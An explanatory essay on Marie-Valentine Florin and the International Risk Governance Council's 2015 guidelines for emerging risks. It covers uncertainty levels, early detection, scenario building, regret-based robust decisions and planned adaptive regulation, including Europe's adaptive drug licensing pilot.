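# Marie-Valentine Florin on emerging risks and the adaptive governance of AI

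## Who is Marie-Valentine Florin, and why treat unfamiliar risks differently?

Marie-Valentine Florin is a retired specialist in risk governance, which covers the institutions, rules and processes through which many parties identify, assess, decide on and communicate about a risk. She ran the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss non-profit foundation that advised governments and companies on risks from new technologies until it closed in 2023. She wrote IRGC's 2015 guidelines on emerging risks with Chabane Mazri, a researcher on leave from the French institute Ineris. Emerging risks are either new or familiar but appearing in unfamiliar conditions. Mazri and Florin argue that they need to be handled differently from other risks because at first nobody can attach reliable probabilities to them.

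According to IRGC's profile, *Marie-Valentine Florin*, she studied public policy and management at Sciences Po in Paris, worked in socio-cultural research and marketing for an international firm from 1984 to 1999, and later advised local authorities on sustainable development. She joined IRGC in 2006. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), a history by eight people who took part in its work, records that she succeeded Christopher Bunting as Secretary General. By June 2012, when the staff moved from Geneva to EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, she was Managing Director. From 2016 she also directed EPFL's risk governance centre. IRGC described her main task as securing strategy, partnerships and finances, and she led the process for choosing projects. Other people wrote much of what IRGC published in those years, so its reports don't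 necessarily express her views.

IRGC grew out of informal talks at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland among business, government and academic leaders, who had concluded that nobody could simply "manage" or "control" many of the risks they were discussing. The Swiss government helped to set up the foundation in Geneva in 2003. Until 2012 its money came from two Swiss federal bodies and from companies such as the reinsurer Swiss Re and the electricity producer EDF, and four governments (Austria, the US, China and South Korea) gave money or help in kind. After the move, EPFL provided most of the funding. IRGC worked on subjects ranging from nanotechnology to space debris and, in later years, decision-making algorithms and deepfakes. Morgan and colleagues attribute its closure to the difficulty of finding further backers for an academic institution that acted as a think tank for an international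 audience. After exploring mergers with other Swiss bodies, its leaders closed it and passed the remaining assets to a laboratory at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss federal research centre.

### From a general framework to the 2015 guidelines

The guidelines followed ten years of work, most of it led by other people. A team under Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart wrote IRGC's risk governance framework, which the foundation published as a white paper in 2005 and summarised in IRGC (2017). IRGC lists its five linked phases as pre-assessment, appraisal, characterisation and evaluation, management, and communication. Renn's team meant the framework for all kinds of risk. A 2009 report then catalogued common "deficits" in risk governance, meaning failures in structures and processes that let risks be handled badly. That report led IRGC to the question of new risks.

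Florin's name appears early in that project, with EPFL's catalogue listing her as sole author of a concept note, *Emerging Risks* (Florin, 2010), which draws on a 2009 roundtable about why and how risks emerge. Graham, Fineberg and colleagues (2010) wrote the larger study of the same year, *The Emergence of Risks*. They asked what conditions let dangers develop, instead of following the usual practice of listing the next dangers. They compare these conditions to "fertile ground" in which a seed may or may not sprout, depending on the nutrients.

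They name twelve such conditions. Some are physical or technical. For instance, when systems grow more connected and run faster, they lose the slack that would have absorbed a fault, and positive feedback can then amplify a small disturbance. Others concern people, as when one party lacks key information that another holds, or when incentives reward risk-taking and discourage prevention. Another is delay, since a harm that appears only after many years is hard to detect and easy for a manager with a short horizon to ignore. The experts' examples include rising obesity, which they attribute to changing social dynamics and economic forces. The same factors can also weaken a risk.

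The executive summary of IRGC's *The Emergence of Risks* (2010) also explains why organisations neglect emerging risks. A decision-maker with a limited budget finds it hard to justify spending on a danger of uncertain likelihood when known dangers still need better management. This neglect can be reasonable, and any method for dealing with emerging risks has to be funded from the same budget.

In her article *IRGC's approach to emerging risks*, published in the *Journal of Risk Research*, Florin (2013) summarises the reports on deficits and on contributing factors. She sorts the deficits into those of assessment and those of management, and suggests that the approach could improve industrial, environmental and workplace safety. The article mainly explains work that IRGC had already published.

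IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) turned this material into a five-step process that runs from early detection to the review of decisions. EPFL's catalogue lists Mazri and Florin as the authors. According to the acknowledgements, Mazri did the research and was the principal author, while Renn and Florin led the project. EPFL and Swiss Re funded the project. The acknowledgements also describe the views as the authors' own, not a consensus judgement by IRGC, its reviewers or its sponsors.

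Mazri and Florin wrote for practitioners in business and the public sector, especially senior managers. They offer a road map or checklist for each organisation to adapt, and say they don't aim to build a theory or analyse particular risks. They think one document can serve both audiences because ministries and companies share a tendency to think short term, under pressure from elections and quarterly returns respectively.

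### What makes a risk "emerging"

Mazri and Florin define emerging risks as "new risks or familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions". They treat the definition as a working tool that an organisation may adjust. They also cite a proposal by the risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven to make knowledge the key concept. On that view, whether a risk is emerging depends on what somebody knows about it. For practical purposes, Mazri and Florin distinguish three types of emerging risk.

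- **Unknown effects of something new.** A product, service or behaviour is so recent that science has little to report about its consequences, above all when it meets technologies and practices already in use. The examples in 2015 were nanotechnology and synthetic biology (the engineering of biological parts and organisms). Authorities have to decide whether to authorise the thing, and with what safeguards.
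- **Surprises from interconnected systems.** Engineers may understand each component well and still not know how a failure in one will affect the others. Energy, transport and communication networks are the standard cases. The collapse of a large electricity grid is a sudden shift of a whole system, which an inspection of its parts one by one may not reveal.
- **Known technologies in changed contexts.** The technology is old but its surroundings have moved: infrastructure ages, regulations change, or a good safety record makes people complacent. Mazri and Florin point to commercial aviation as an industry where managing this type matters. Practices that seemed well established may no longer fit.

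One technology can fit more than one type. The guidelines use synthetic biology as an example of unknown effects, but Morgan and colleagues describe how standardised genetic parts lowered the skill needed for genetic engineering. Attention then turned to its spread from universities to high schools and from company laboratories to garages, which is a change of context. The types are therefore more useful for prompting different questions than for sorting technologies.

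A familiar risk, by contrast, is a known risk in known conditions, with recognisable patterns and a way of managing it that has worked before. Mazri and Florin place emerging and familiar risks on a continuum. As people gather information and try out measures, an emerging risk gradually becomes more familiar, and it can then join the risks that an organisation manages routinely. It may also turn out to be tolerable, or fade away. A change of context can also make an old risk unfamiliar again. A risk that one manager has handled for years may be new to another, so two organisations can correctly place the same risk at different points on the continuum.

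### Four levels of uncertainty

Mazri and Florin borrow a scale from Walker, Marchau and Swanson (2010) to explain why the unfamiliar end of this continuum needs its own methods. *Addressing Deep Uncertainty Using Adaptive Policies* treats uncertainty as the gap between what policymakers know and what they would need to know to choose the best policy. The missing knowledge can be about the outside world, the model of how the system works, the outcomes, or the weight that different people put on those outcomes. The scale runs between complete certainty and total ignorance, neither of which counts as a level.

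Walker (2014) defines the levels plainly in *Adapt or Perish*, and Marchau and colleagues (2019) add everyday examples in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject.

| Level | What the decision-maker knows | Illustration | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clear enough future and one model of the system | Mail delivery | Vary the model's inputs slightly and see how far the results move |
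| 2 | Several possible futures, each with a probability | Choosing a supermarket queue | Probability and statistics |
| 3 | Several plausible futures, without probabilities | Leaving an umbrella in the car in case of rain | Scenarios, and a choice that does well enough in most of them |
| 4 | Only that the future is unknown | A "black swan", an extreme event to which nothing in the past pointed | Plans that people can change as information arrives |

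Mazri and Florin place emerging risks at Levels 3 and 4. Deep uncertainty is the common name for a situation without reliable probabilities, but Walker and Marchau and colleagues use the term only for Level 4.

Ordinary risk assessment works at Levels 1 and 2. A typical tool is the bow-tie diagram, which has a hazardous event in the middle, such as a leak of pressurised gas. On the left, the analyst draws the faults that could cause the event, such as overpressure. On the right are the further failures that could turn it into an explosion, such as a gas detector that does not respond. The analyst then gives each path across the diagram an estimate of the damage and a probability based on past frequencies or expert judgement. All of this depends on someone being able to list the relevant events and put numbers on them.

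Mazri and Florin see two limits on that list. One is temporal, because analysts study what seems plausible today and give little thought to how the system may evolve. The other is social, because each profession decides by habit how far to go in imagining what could happen. Risk assessments of nuclear power plants routinely consider plane crashes, while assessments of other infrastructure generally leave them out, although a plane can hit either.

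The Channel Tunnel shows how such an omission can make forecasts wrong. Marchau and colleagues recount that most passenger forecasts ignored low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still did not carry the predicted number of passengers. Because the errors came from missing factors, more careful statistics on the factors already included would not have helped much.

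Mazri and Florin add an argument from arithmetic. Imagine an event tree, a diagram in which every junction splits into possible next events. Suppose that the route to the future passes through five junctions, and that at each one the likeliest branch has a probability of 0.8. The probability of the likeliest route is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328,

which leaves a chance of 0.672 that events take some other course. The calculation goes a little further if each junction has only two branches. There are then 32 routes, and the chance of leaving the likeliest one at exactly one junction is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.410. A future with one surprise in it is more probable than a future with none.

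The example is sound, but it supports a narrower point than the one it accompanies. Every probability in it is known, so it belongs to Level 2, and it is an argument against planning for a single most likely future. An analyst who considers the whole tree already has the figure of 0.672 and can plan for it. The argument for different methods at Levels 3 and 4 has to be that there are no trustworthy probabilities for the branches, and perhaps no agreed list of branches. Walker says that analysts at those levels should stop asking what will happen and ask which of the actions available today would serve best given that nobody can predict it.

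Not everyone accepts that experts should withhold probabilities. Marchau and colleagues report a dispute over climate scenarios in which one side holds that uncertainty about emissions rules out reliable probability distributions. The other side replies that if experts give no numbers, non-experts will supply worse ones. This objection also has force for emerging risks, because an organisation with fifty candidate threats and money to study only five must rank them somehow. Mazri and Florin warn that focusing on likelihood or impact can mislead at an early stage, and they prefer to begin with what the organisation has that could be exposed. But they admit that filtering the candidates requires "some form of likelihood", so rough probabilities are still used in screening, as provisional assumptions.

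The authors also acknowledge a limit of their three types in a footnote. The categories do not exclude risks of low probability and high consequence, but they were not designed to anticipate such risks or, in the extreme case, "unknown unknowns", the dangers nobody has yet thought to ask about. This fits poorly with the authors' aim of helping decision-makers at Level 4, where Walker places black swans. A manager can use the three types to organize existing concerns, but will need another way to find risks that nobody has raised.

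## How do the guidelines detect a risk early, and who takes part?

An organisation has to search for risks that nobody has raised yet. It does this in the first two of the guidelines' five steps, by making sense of the present and exploring the future, then developing scenarios. In the other three, it generates options and chooses a strategy, carries it out, and reviews both the risk and the decisions. Organisations often revise their list of risks only after an accident, a near miss or a visible change around them, such as a change in regulation. Mazri and Florin accept that reacting is sometimes all anyone can do, but they want the search to be a routine that needs no trigger.

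### Step 1: from weak signals to a shortlist

To detect a risk early, an organisation looks for weak signals, meaning information that is still poor, uncertain and open to conflicting interpretations. A weak signal might be a finding in a research paper, a press release or growing concern among the people affected. An organisation without its own analysts can start from lists that foresight agencies, consultancies and international bodies publish.

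An organisation that wants to search for risks itself can use three main methods, alone or together. It can regularly ask a panel of experts what changes they see, through questionnaires, essays or workshops. It can run software over large bodies of text, from scientific papers to social media, to see whether a keyword or a type of event turns up more often. It can also look for the conditions in which risks tend to grow, before there is any sign of a particular harm.

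Organisations differ in how widely they search. IRGC's appendix to the guidelines describes how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) at first screened all kinds of sources without a focus. After an external review in 2012, EFSA narrowed the first stage to recommendations from experts. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, kept a broad search for signals about chemicals, and experts then judge whether exposure to a substance causes the suspected harm. EFSA's method wastes less effort on vague threats, but it is more likely to miss a danger that none of its experts has in mind.

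The third method relies on the twelve contributing factors from IRGC's 2010 study. The first seven fall roughly into two groups, one concerning knowledge and systems and the other society. *Contributing Factors to the Emergence of Systemic Risks*, an article about the list, treats the last five as matters of personal or institutional decision, though it notes that the categories overlap.

| Where the condition lies | Contributing factors |
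|---|---|
| Knowledge and the behaviour of systems | Scientific unknowns; loss of safety margins; positive feedback; varying susceptibility to harm |
| Society and technology | Conflicts over interests, values and science; social dynamics; technological advances |
| Decisions by people and institutions | Mismatched time horizons; communication; information asymmetries; perverse incentives; malicious motives |

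Research could settle some scientific unknowns but not others. In both cases people may miss a risk, overestimate it, or underestimate it. An unknown can also persist because somebody prefers it that way. Mazri and Florin mention US food manufacturers that opposed public funding for research on the harms of trans fats, which are used in frying and processed foods.

The loss of safety margins, or slack, is a problem for electricity grids exposed to solar storms. Protecting the grids means restoring spare capacity, which requires heavy investment and cooperation among many parties.

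Information asymmetries can arise by design or by accident. A manufacturer may know of a fault that its customers and regulator don't. Secrecy sometimes lowers a risk, as when a software company doesn't disclose a security hole until it has a fix. The more common worry is that people who discover the secret will lose trust and stop cooperating, which makes the risk harder to manage.

Perverse incentives can discourage people from reporting a danger as well as from preventing it. A middle manager who expects blame for raising a problem has good reason to keep quiet. IRGC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) lists such incentives, along with ageing infrastructure, among the reasons cold weather did so much damage in Texas in February 2021 despite earlier warnings.

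These conditions exist before the harm does, so an analyst can look for them directly. An analyst can spot a missing reserve or a badly designed bonus scheme without knowing which component will fail first. But the conditions are common. Some of the twelve may apply to every risk, according to the article on the list, and Mazri and Florin attach no weights to them. An analyst can use the list to decide where to look, but will need something else to separate serious threats from minor ones.

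Next comes interpretation. Analysts connect the possible threat to something the organisation values, describe the mechanism by which it could grow, and note what might strengthen or weaken it. They then set out the case for and against studying it further. There will usually be more candidates than anyone can study, and the guidelines suggest six criteria for reducing them:

- how exposed the organisation is to the threat;
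- how vulnerable it is, meaning how badly it would cope;
- how severe the effect on its business or core values could be;
- how likely the threat seems;
- how much time remains before it arrives;
- how aware competitors and civil society are of it.

Mazri and Florin point out that a threat or opportunity ten or more years away may still call for a decision now. They draw on a 2013 exercise in which an institute at Cranfield University in England rated 24 threats and opportunities by importance and expected timing.

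They also warn that filtering is "not a neutral process", because the choice of criteria can strongly affect what is kept. The organisations they studied use different criteria. The reinsurer Swiss Re has a system called SONAR that collects hints of danger from employees, outside experts and the media. Its staff filter them first by features such as novelty and time to impact, then by the areas of insurance business affected and the total possible losses. RIVM includes social and ethical aspects among its criteria. The Dutch government's national risk assessment covered deaths, long-term damage to plants and animals, and violations of the democratic system. A new chemical that harmed wildlife but led to few insurance claims could therefore drop off Swiss Re's list but stay on both Dutch lists.

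### Step 2: scenarios and intervention points

Once analysts have a shortlist of threats, they need to work out how each could unfold, using scenarios (hypothetical sequences of events). They can rely on formal models where they understand the causes well, but elsewhere they have to tell a plausible story.

Mazri and Florin distinguish three types of scenario by purpose. In a predictive scenario, often called business as usual, the rules that have governed the system so far continue to apply. In a normative scenario, participants agree on a future they want and work backwards to what would have to happen first. In an explorative scenario, they ask "what if?" and describe several futures that could develop from the present, without attaching probabilities. For rising obesity, the appendix's example, a predictive scenario might extend the present trend, a normative one might start from a target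 rate, and an explorative one might describe what would follow from a sharp change in food prices or working habits.

Step 2 relies mainly on explorative scenarios because emerging risks lack reliable probabilities. Each scenario has to cover the factors that would amplify or weaken the threat, the events or tipping points that could speed it up or slow it down, and the consequences for the organisation. Its makers should also state their assumptions and say which mechanisms and events they left out. In the case of the Channel Tunnel, this rule would have exposed any forecaster who had thought of low-cost airlines and ignored them, but it would not have helped one who had never thought of them.

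The set of scenarios should include a reference case and a worst case, and the scenarios should differ clearly from one another. The set should be small enough for managers to use but large enough to cover much of the range of possibilities. People tend to overrate whichever scenario sounds most plausible, so the guidelines strongly recommend an outside facilitator. This work takes a lot of resources, and a scenario can be out of date by the time it is published. An organisation can use scenarios made by others, but managers may not engage with scenarios they didn't help build.

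The practical result of Step 2 is a set of intervention points, the moments when a prepared measure can still change how the risk develops. To find them, analysts identify the critical events in each scenario and ask what someone could do before each one. Suppose a factory plans to use a new material that is suspected, but not proven, to be dangerous. Before any of it reaches the environment, the company can switch to a safer material or monitor the effects for longer. Afterwards, it may be unable to get the material back. The intervention point therefore comes before release, and the company needs to have the substitute or the monitoring ready by then. Intervention points are often brief, which leaves little time to design a measure from scratch.

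### When nobody with authority acts

Detecting a risk early is useless if the people who control the budget don't act on it. The guidelines' main example is Kodak, which led the world market for photographic film in the 1980s and went bankrupt in 2012. Its engineers had developed digital technology in the 1970s, and people inside the company raised alerts. But film was so profitable that nothing forced managers to risk money on new products. By the time Kodak turned to digital photography, competitors held most of the market.

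*Assessing and Managing Emerging Risks* (Barrager and North, 2010), a background paper for IRGC, quotes the US National Academy of Engineering on how often missed signals and dismissed alerts are found after a catastrophe. The Kodak case is good evidence that detecting a risk is not enough. It is much weaker evidence about which warnings to believe, because people who look back from a disaster have little reason to count the similar alerts that came to nothing. A manager therefore can't conclude from it that every internal warning deserves investment.

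Governments had the same trouble with Covid-19. IRGC observed in its annual report that many had included a pandemic in their national risk assessments but had no plan for a large one. The main exceptions were countries, mostly in Asia, with recent experience of SARS and MERS.

Mazri and Florin try to close this gap by involving senior decision-makers from the start. In Step 1, experts and analysts detect and describe the signals. Senior decision-makers approve the results, choose which issues go forward and set the resources. In Step 2, specialists in futures studies run the scenario work, and the decision-makers confirm their commitment with money, rewards and assigned responsibilities. EFSA's experience supports this arrangement. Its decision-makers benefited from gradually getting used to issues that could at first seem unrealistic or remote from their concerns.

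The emerging risk conductor coordinates these people. Conductors bring experts and managers together, check that the methods are scientifically sound and within the organisation's means, encourage dissent, and report what the process finds. A company might give the job to its chief risk officer, and in some governments a chief scientific adviser does something similar. The guidelines advise conductors against becoming a "prophet of doom", and suggest that they also announce when a threat has been removed from the list or has turned out to include an opportunity.

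But a conductor cannot decide on the response. A separate "risk owner", if the organisation has one, is responsible for managing a particular risk, and senior management chooses the strategy. At Kodak, a conductor could have taken the engineers' warning to senior managers, who could still have declined to act on it.

### Bringing in people from outside

The guidelines give outside stakeholders a less definite role. Mazri and Florin do not list them among the key participants in Steps 1 and 2, although they want scenario-building to be open to people with different values and political views. IRGC explained the case for involving outside stakeholders more fully in its general work on risk governance.

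Involving people who live with a risk helps because they often notice things that experts miss, and people are more likely to accept a decision they helped make. Involvement also matters when a dispute is about values, which no measurement can settle. IRGC gives the example of shale gas in Germany in its 2017 introduction to the risk governance framework. The industry had economic motives, national politicians cared about secure and affordable energy, and local communities worried about their environment, health and jobs. Operators underestimated the need to involve those communities and cancelled their plans after the communities mobilised against the pilot projects.

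IRGC contrasts this with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It says the agreement succeeded because industrial, scientific and political groups were included in working out a solution. By 2005, the level of ozone-depleting gases in the stratosphere had fallen 8–9% from its peak in 1992–94. The fall shows that the agreement worked, but one case can't establish how much of its success was due to who took part in the talks.

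In *Involving Stakeholders in the Risk Governance Process*, Florin and Parker (2020) argue that considering people's perceptions, concerns and opinions is as necessary as assessing a risk technically. Their guide mainly explains why to involve stakeholders and gives some general principles for doing so, with examples from climate engineering, wildfires and Covid-19. It updates a 2013 guide that advised organisers to decide what they wanted to achieve before choosing a method.

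IRGC's *Stakeholder Involvement*, a web page about the 2020 guide, sets out three possible aims for involving stakeholders. Communication is meant to help people understand a risk better or to change their behaviour. For example, a company might send its neighbours a leaflet about a new plant without giving them a say in whether it gets built. Consultation is meant to find out what the public prefers or to obtain informed consent. Deliberation gives participants more power, because they help make the decision and may commit themselves to it or share in regulating the risk.

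The main difficulty a risk presents determines who should take part. IRGC calls this scheme an "escalator" because each level adds a group to those already involved.

| Main characteristic of the risk | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: familiar routines are enough | Regulators and industry experts | Apply existing methods |
| Complex: many causes interact and are hard to trace | The same, plus outside scientists | Learn as much as possible about the risk and ways to reduce it |
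| Uncertain: the evidence leaves the consequences open | The same, plus affected stakeholders | Decide together on the best way forward |
| Ambiguous: people disagree about what the risk means or whether to accept it | The same, plus civil society | Debate the risk and its wider implications |

IRGC warns of "paralysis by analysis" when a process is too inclusive. But the scheme can't be used until somebody has classified the risk, and early on that will usually be the organisation's own experts. If the experts treat the risk as a technical question when the neighbours fear for their health, the neighbours may not be consulted until they protest. Emerging risks are especially easy to misclassify, so it would probably be safer to begin with a wider group than the first classification suggests and narrow it later.

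### Whose risk does the process count?

Three of the six filtering criteria refer to the organisation itself: its exposure, its vulnerability, and the effect on its business or core values. A company could therefore follow Step 1 correctly and discard a threat that would badly hurt its neighbours but do the company little harm. One expected output of the step is a list of threats irrelevant to the organisation's objectives. Fairness comes up in Step 3, after the threat has been discarded, when Mazri and Florin suggest judging each response partly by how it distributes costs and benefits.

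An organisation's core values can include the safety of other people, and the conductor may adapt the criteria. The problem is also smaller for a public body such as EFSA, whose job is to protect the public. Even a company can face lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers if it harms others, but these consequences are least likely when the harm is delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace to its source. Kodak's managers failed to act on a threat to their own company, so it would be optimistic to expect more of managers when strangers would bear the loss.

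Involving outsiders helps most before the filtering, when they can name harms that the organisation has no reason of its own to look for, and much less if they can only comment on a finished list. In a real deliberation they could insist on keeping a threat under study, but the guidelines are voluntary, so no organisation has to give them that power. People who will be harmed decades from now by a slow-acting danger can't take part at all.

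A conductor could answer more of the objection by scoring harm to others separately from harm to the organisation. The Dutch national assessment shows that officials can rate threats by their effects on people, nature and democratic institutions. If a company preferred not to count such effects, a regulator would still have to make it do so.

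## How should decisions and rules change as evidence accumulates?

Once an organisation has its scenarios and intervention points, it must choose what to do while the evidence is still poor. Step 3 of the guidelines offers six options, which can be combined. Mazri and Florin want managers to prepare options for every scenario in advance, so they don't face a yes-or-no choice at the last moment.

| Option | When it fits | Example |
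|---|---|---|
| Act on the factors that contribute to the risk | Someone can control those factors, alone or with others | The EU's chemicals law, REACH, makes companies share what they know about a substance |
| Take precautions | The harm could be unacceptable or irreversible, and little is known | Insurers refuse to cover cyberattacks until they can measure the risk |
| Reduce vulnerability | Stopping the chain of events is impossible or too costly | A retailer prepares its shops to keep working after a hurricane |
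| Change the risk appetite (how much risk the organisation is willing to take) | The expected benefit is large and the organisation could bear the loss | A company accepts a risk and sets money aside for it |
| Use ordinary risk management | A well-understood risk has moved into new conditions | Malaria spreads to higher altitudes as the climate warms |
| Do nothing but keep watching | The threat seems too implausible or too small to justify action now | A company drops its plans for a threat but still follows the research |

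An organisation can take precautions by banning an activity, or by allowing it on a small scale, keeping the possible harm limited and at least partly reversible, and using the time for research. Mazri and Florin warn that the second approach cannot last forever, so managers should decide in advance what would make them act more firmly.

Reducing vulnerability helps even against events that nobody predicted in detail. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, Walmart already had an emergency unit of six to ten people that could grow to 60. Store managers could act without asking for approval, and one drove a bulldozer through a ruined shop to recover undamaged goods for residents. The company shipped 2,500 truckloads of merchandise in three weeks and reached the worst-hit areas much faster than the federal emergency agency. It used private weather forecasts, but much of its preparation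 would have helped wherever the storm had hit.

Risk appetite can go down as well as up. The 2008 financial crisis showed that some banks had been taking more risk than they could bear. An organisation that chooses to do nothing must still pay for continued monitoring and explain its choice to people who might mistake it for ignorance.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

When decision-makers have reliable probabilities, the standard method is to multiply the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. Without reliable probabilities, they may pick an option that looks best for one future but turns out badly in another. Mazri and Florin therefore recommend robust decisions, which do well enough across many possible futures but may not be the best in any of them.

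Suppose that a regulator can approve a new product fully, ban it, or approve it in stages. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| Option | Harmless future | Moderate future | Severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 10 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Staged approval | 6 | 2 | −3 | 4 |

An optimist who compares only the best results picks full approval, because 10 is the highest number in the table. A pessimist who compares only the worst results picks the ban, because its result is never below 0. Mazri and Florin mention both rules but think they may be too simple for complex, long-term problems.

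A regulator can instead look at regret, which is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future. In the severe future the best available payoff is 0, so the regret of full approval is 0 − (−20) = 20. The ban's largest regret is 10, the payoff it gives up in the harmless future. Staged approval has regrets of 4, 0 and 3, so its largest is 4. A regulator who wants to minimize the largest regret therefore picks staged approval.

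Regret is one measure of robustness. Another is the number of futures in which an option reaches a minimum acceptable payoff. If the minimum is 0, the ban wins because it passes in all three futures. If the minimum is 1, staged approval wins because it passes in two. The regulator therefore has to judge what payoff is good enough.

Rough probabilities can still help. If we leave out the moderate future and call the probability of the severe one *p*, full approval is worth 10 − 30*p* on average, staged approval 6 − 9*p*, and the ban 0. Staged approval is the best choice whenever *p* lies between about 0.19 and 0.67, so two experts who put *p* at 25% and 60% could still agree on staged approval.

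But the rule favours staged approval only if the stages limit the damage. If staged approval lost 12 in the severe future instead of 3, its largest regret would be 12, and the rule would favour the ban. The method also requires a list of futures and some estimate of the payoffs, and these may not be available when a risk is very new.

### Reviewing the decision

In Step 4, the organisation carries out its strategy by assigning people, money and responsibilities to it. In Step 5, it monitors whether the chosen measures are working and whether the threat is developing as the scenarios assumed. If the threat develops differently, the organisation may have to change its strategy even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

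Mazri and Florin prefer leading indicators, which give an idea of what is coming, to lagging indicators, which record what has already happened. For the factory that plans to use a suspect new material, rising traces of it in the waste water would be a leading indicator, while illness among the neighbours would be a lagging one. By the time doctors notice the illness, it may be too late to get the material back.

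In Step 3, managers therefore identify two thresholds before they act. Below the threshold of acceptability, the risk is too small to need intervention, and beyond the threshold of irreversibility, intervention no longer works. The organisation has to respond between the two, so it needs indicators that change early enough to leave time for a response. The threshold of irreversibility is hard to find for an unfamiliar risk because the people setting it have usually never seen anyone cross it.

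The organisation keeps monitoring the risk and revises the strategy when new evidence arrives, unless the review shows that the risk has faded or become tolerable or familiar.

Some of that evidence will come from mistakes. The guidelines advise organisations to tolerate failure and not to blame people who try to improve things and fail. But they limit trial and error to mistakes that people can manage and contain "in time and space". If a mistake could threaten the organisation's existence, they recommend learning through simulations instead. This rule is sensible, but a simulation, like a scenario, leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of, so it is least reliable for the surprises that make real experiments dangerous.

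### Rules designed to be revised

Laws go out of date too. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT who advised IRGC, gave an example at a conference it held in London in January 2016. The US Environmental Protection Agency defined genetically engineered organisms as those containing DNA from a different genus. Biologists had since learned to make large changes by deleting or rearranging an organism's own DNA, and the definition did not cover organisms changed in these ways.

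Old rules can also be too strict. Granger Morgan, who chaired IRGC's scientific council for its early work, said regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because nobody understood casting well. Engineers understand it now, but the requirement remains. Morgan feared that a similar rule for 3D-printed metal parts would cancel many of the technology's benefits.

Both examples come from IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report by the secretariat that Florin ran, with contributions from two doctoral students and the organisers. It defines planned adaptive regulation as regulation in which legislators or regulators, early in designing a rule, commit to re-evaluating it periodically and set up a way to collect the information they will need. An unplanned revision after a scandal doesn't qualify, and neither does a review date without a plan for gathering data.

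Oye divided the work into four stages. A government first funds research on a new technology's benefits and risks. It then allows the uses that look most favourable, collects information from them, and corrects the rules. A sunset clause can support this process by ending a rule on a set date unless somebody reviews and renews it. A "red team" can also help by looking for ways companies could get round a proposed rule, while the rule is still easy to change.

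The idea of revising rules has a long history. *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (Wiener, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 1946 US law let affected groups ask agencies to amend a rule and required agencies to explain any refusal to consider the request. Presidents Carter, Clinton, Obama and Trump all ordered agencies to review existing rules, and many EU directives contain review clauses. (Florin did not co-write the study's 2016 version for the European Parliament, *Free trade agreements and patterns of risk regulation*.) Yet agencies have been slow to collect data on how their rules perform. A 2010 survey by Lawrence McCray, Oye and Arthur Petersen identified only five US programmes that tried to make revision routine, including ones on air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety.

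The standard example is the US Clean Air Act, which requires a review of the limits for major air pollutants every five years. Agency staff go through the published research, and an independent scientific committee checks their work. IRGC notes that even here, the effort to produce new research is often the weaker part of the process.

New evidence can be economic as well as scientific. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025, with a review planned for 2017. By early 2016 oil was much cheaper than officials had expected, which weakened the case that the targets would save drivers money. John Graham of Indiana University expected the review to be politically difficult for that reason.

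### Why regulators and companies resist

Planned revision is rare partly because regulators and companies both have reasons to avoid it. Agencies are busy, and an unfavourable review of their own rules would embarrass them. Many regulators fought hard for the rules they have, and fear that reopening them would look arbitrary or encourage demands for deregulation. Companies like predictable rules and suspect that revisions will only make them stricter. Established companies may also benefit from old rules that keep competitors out.

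Wiener and colleagues add that people may take a rule less seriously if they expect it to change. But the prospect of a later review can persuade opponents to accept a rule they would otherwise block.

IRGC answers the complaint about stability by arguing that without planned revision, rules usually still change, but abruptly. As technology and markets change, a fixed rule becomes more outdated until high costs or a crisis force an overhaul. A company can prepare for a review on a known date more easily than for a sudden new law. This is a good argument for announcing the dates and criteria of a review, though the company still won't know what the review will conclude.

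Staged permission also depends on the regulator being able to keep a promise to stop after a bad result, and on the public trusting that it will. David Reiner of Cambridge University told the London conference that Europeans who opposed even pilot projects for shale gas feared that a first well would lead to many more. Their fear was not unreasonable, since, as Morgan pointed out, groups that benefit from a policy can form once it is in place and make it harder to change.

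### What became of staged drug licensing

Europe tested the idea on medicines. A conventional licence is a yes-or-no decision. The guidelines cite scandals such as the one over the drug Mediator in France as evidence that this system has often failed to keep dangerous drugs off the market or remove them quickly. But waiting longer for evidence leaves patients who have no good treatment without a drug that might help them.

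The proposed solution was adaptive licensing, earlier called *progressive licensing*. *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation* (2025) describes how NEWDIGS, a collaborative project hosted by MIT, developed the idea until regulators could test it. In *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (2015), Eichler, Baird and colleagues, including Oye, argued that patients' demand for earlier access and the division of patients into ever smaller treatment groups would make such an approach preferable.

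In March 2014, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a pilot in which a company would first seek approval for a drug's use in a small group of patients who were likely to benefit most. The company would then collect evidence as doctors used the drug, and the regulator would widen or narrow the approved use in response. Before approval, the company had to agree on a plan for collecting this evidence, and the plan became legally binding after approval.

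EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, the announcement that closed the pilot in 2016, reports that companies submitted 62 applications and EMA chose 18 for detailed meetings. Six then received formal advice from EMA together with the bodies that assess whether treatments are worth paying for, and one received scientific advice from EMA alone. EMA judged most of the proposals unsuitable and told the companies to develop their drugs in the traditional way.

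The pilot also changed less than its original name suggests. While it was under way, Mazri and Florin described a staggered authorisation process that replaced the choice between full approval and a ban. EMA later stressed that adaptive pathways used existing tools, including the conditional approvals that the EU had offered since 2006, and was not a new route to authorisation. *The Iterative Development of Medicines* (Nicotera, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes it as an opportunity for discussion among companies, regulators, patients and others before mid-stage clinical trials begin.

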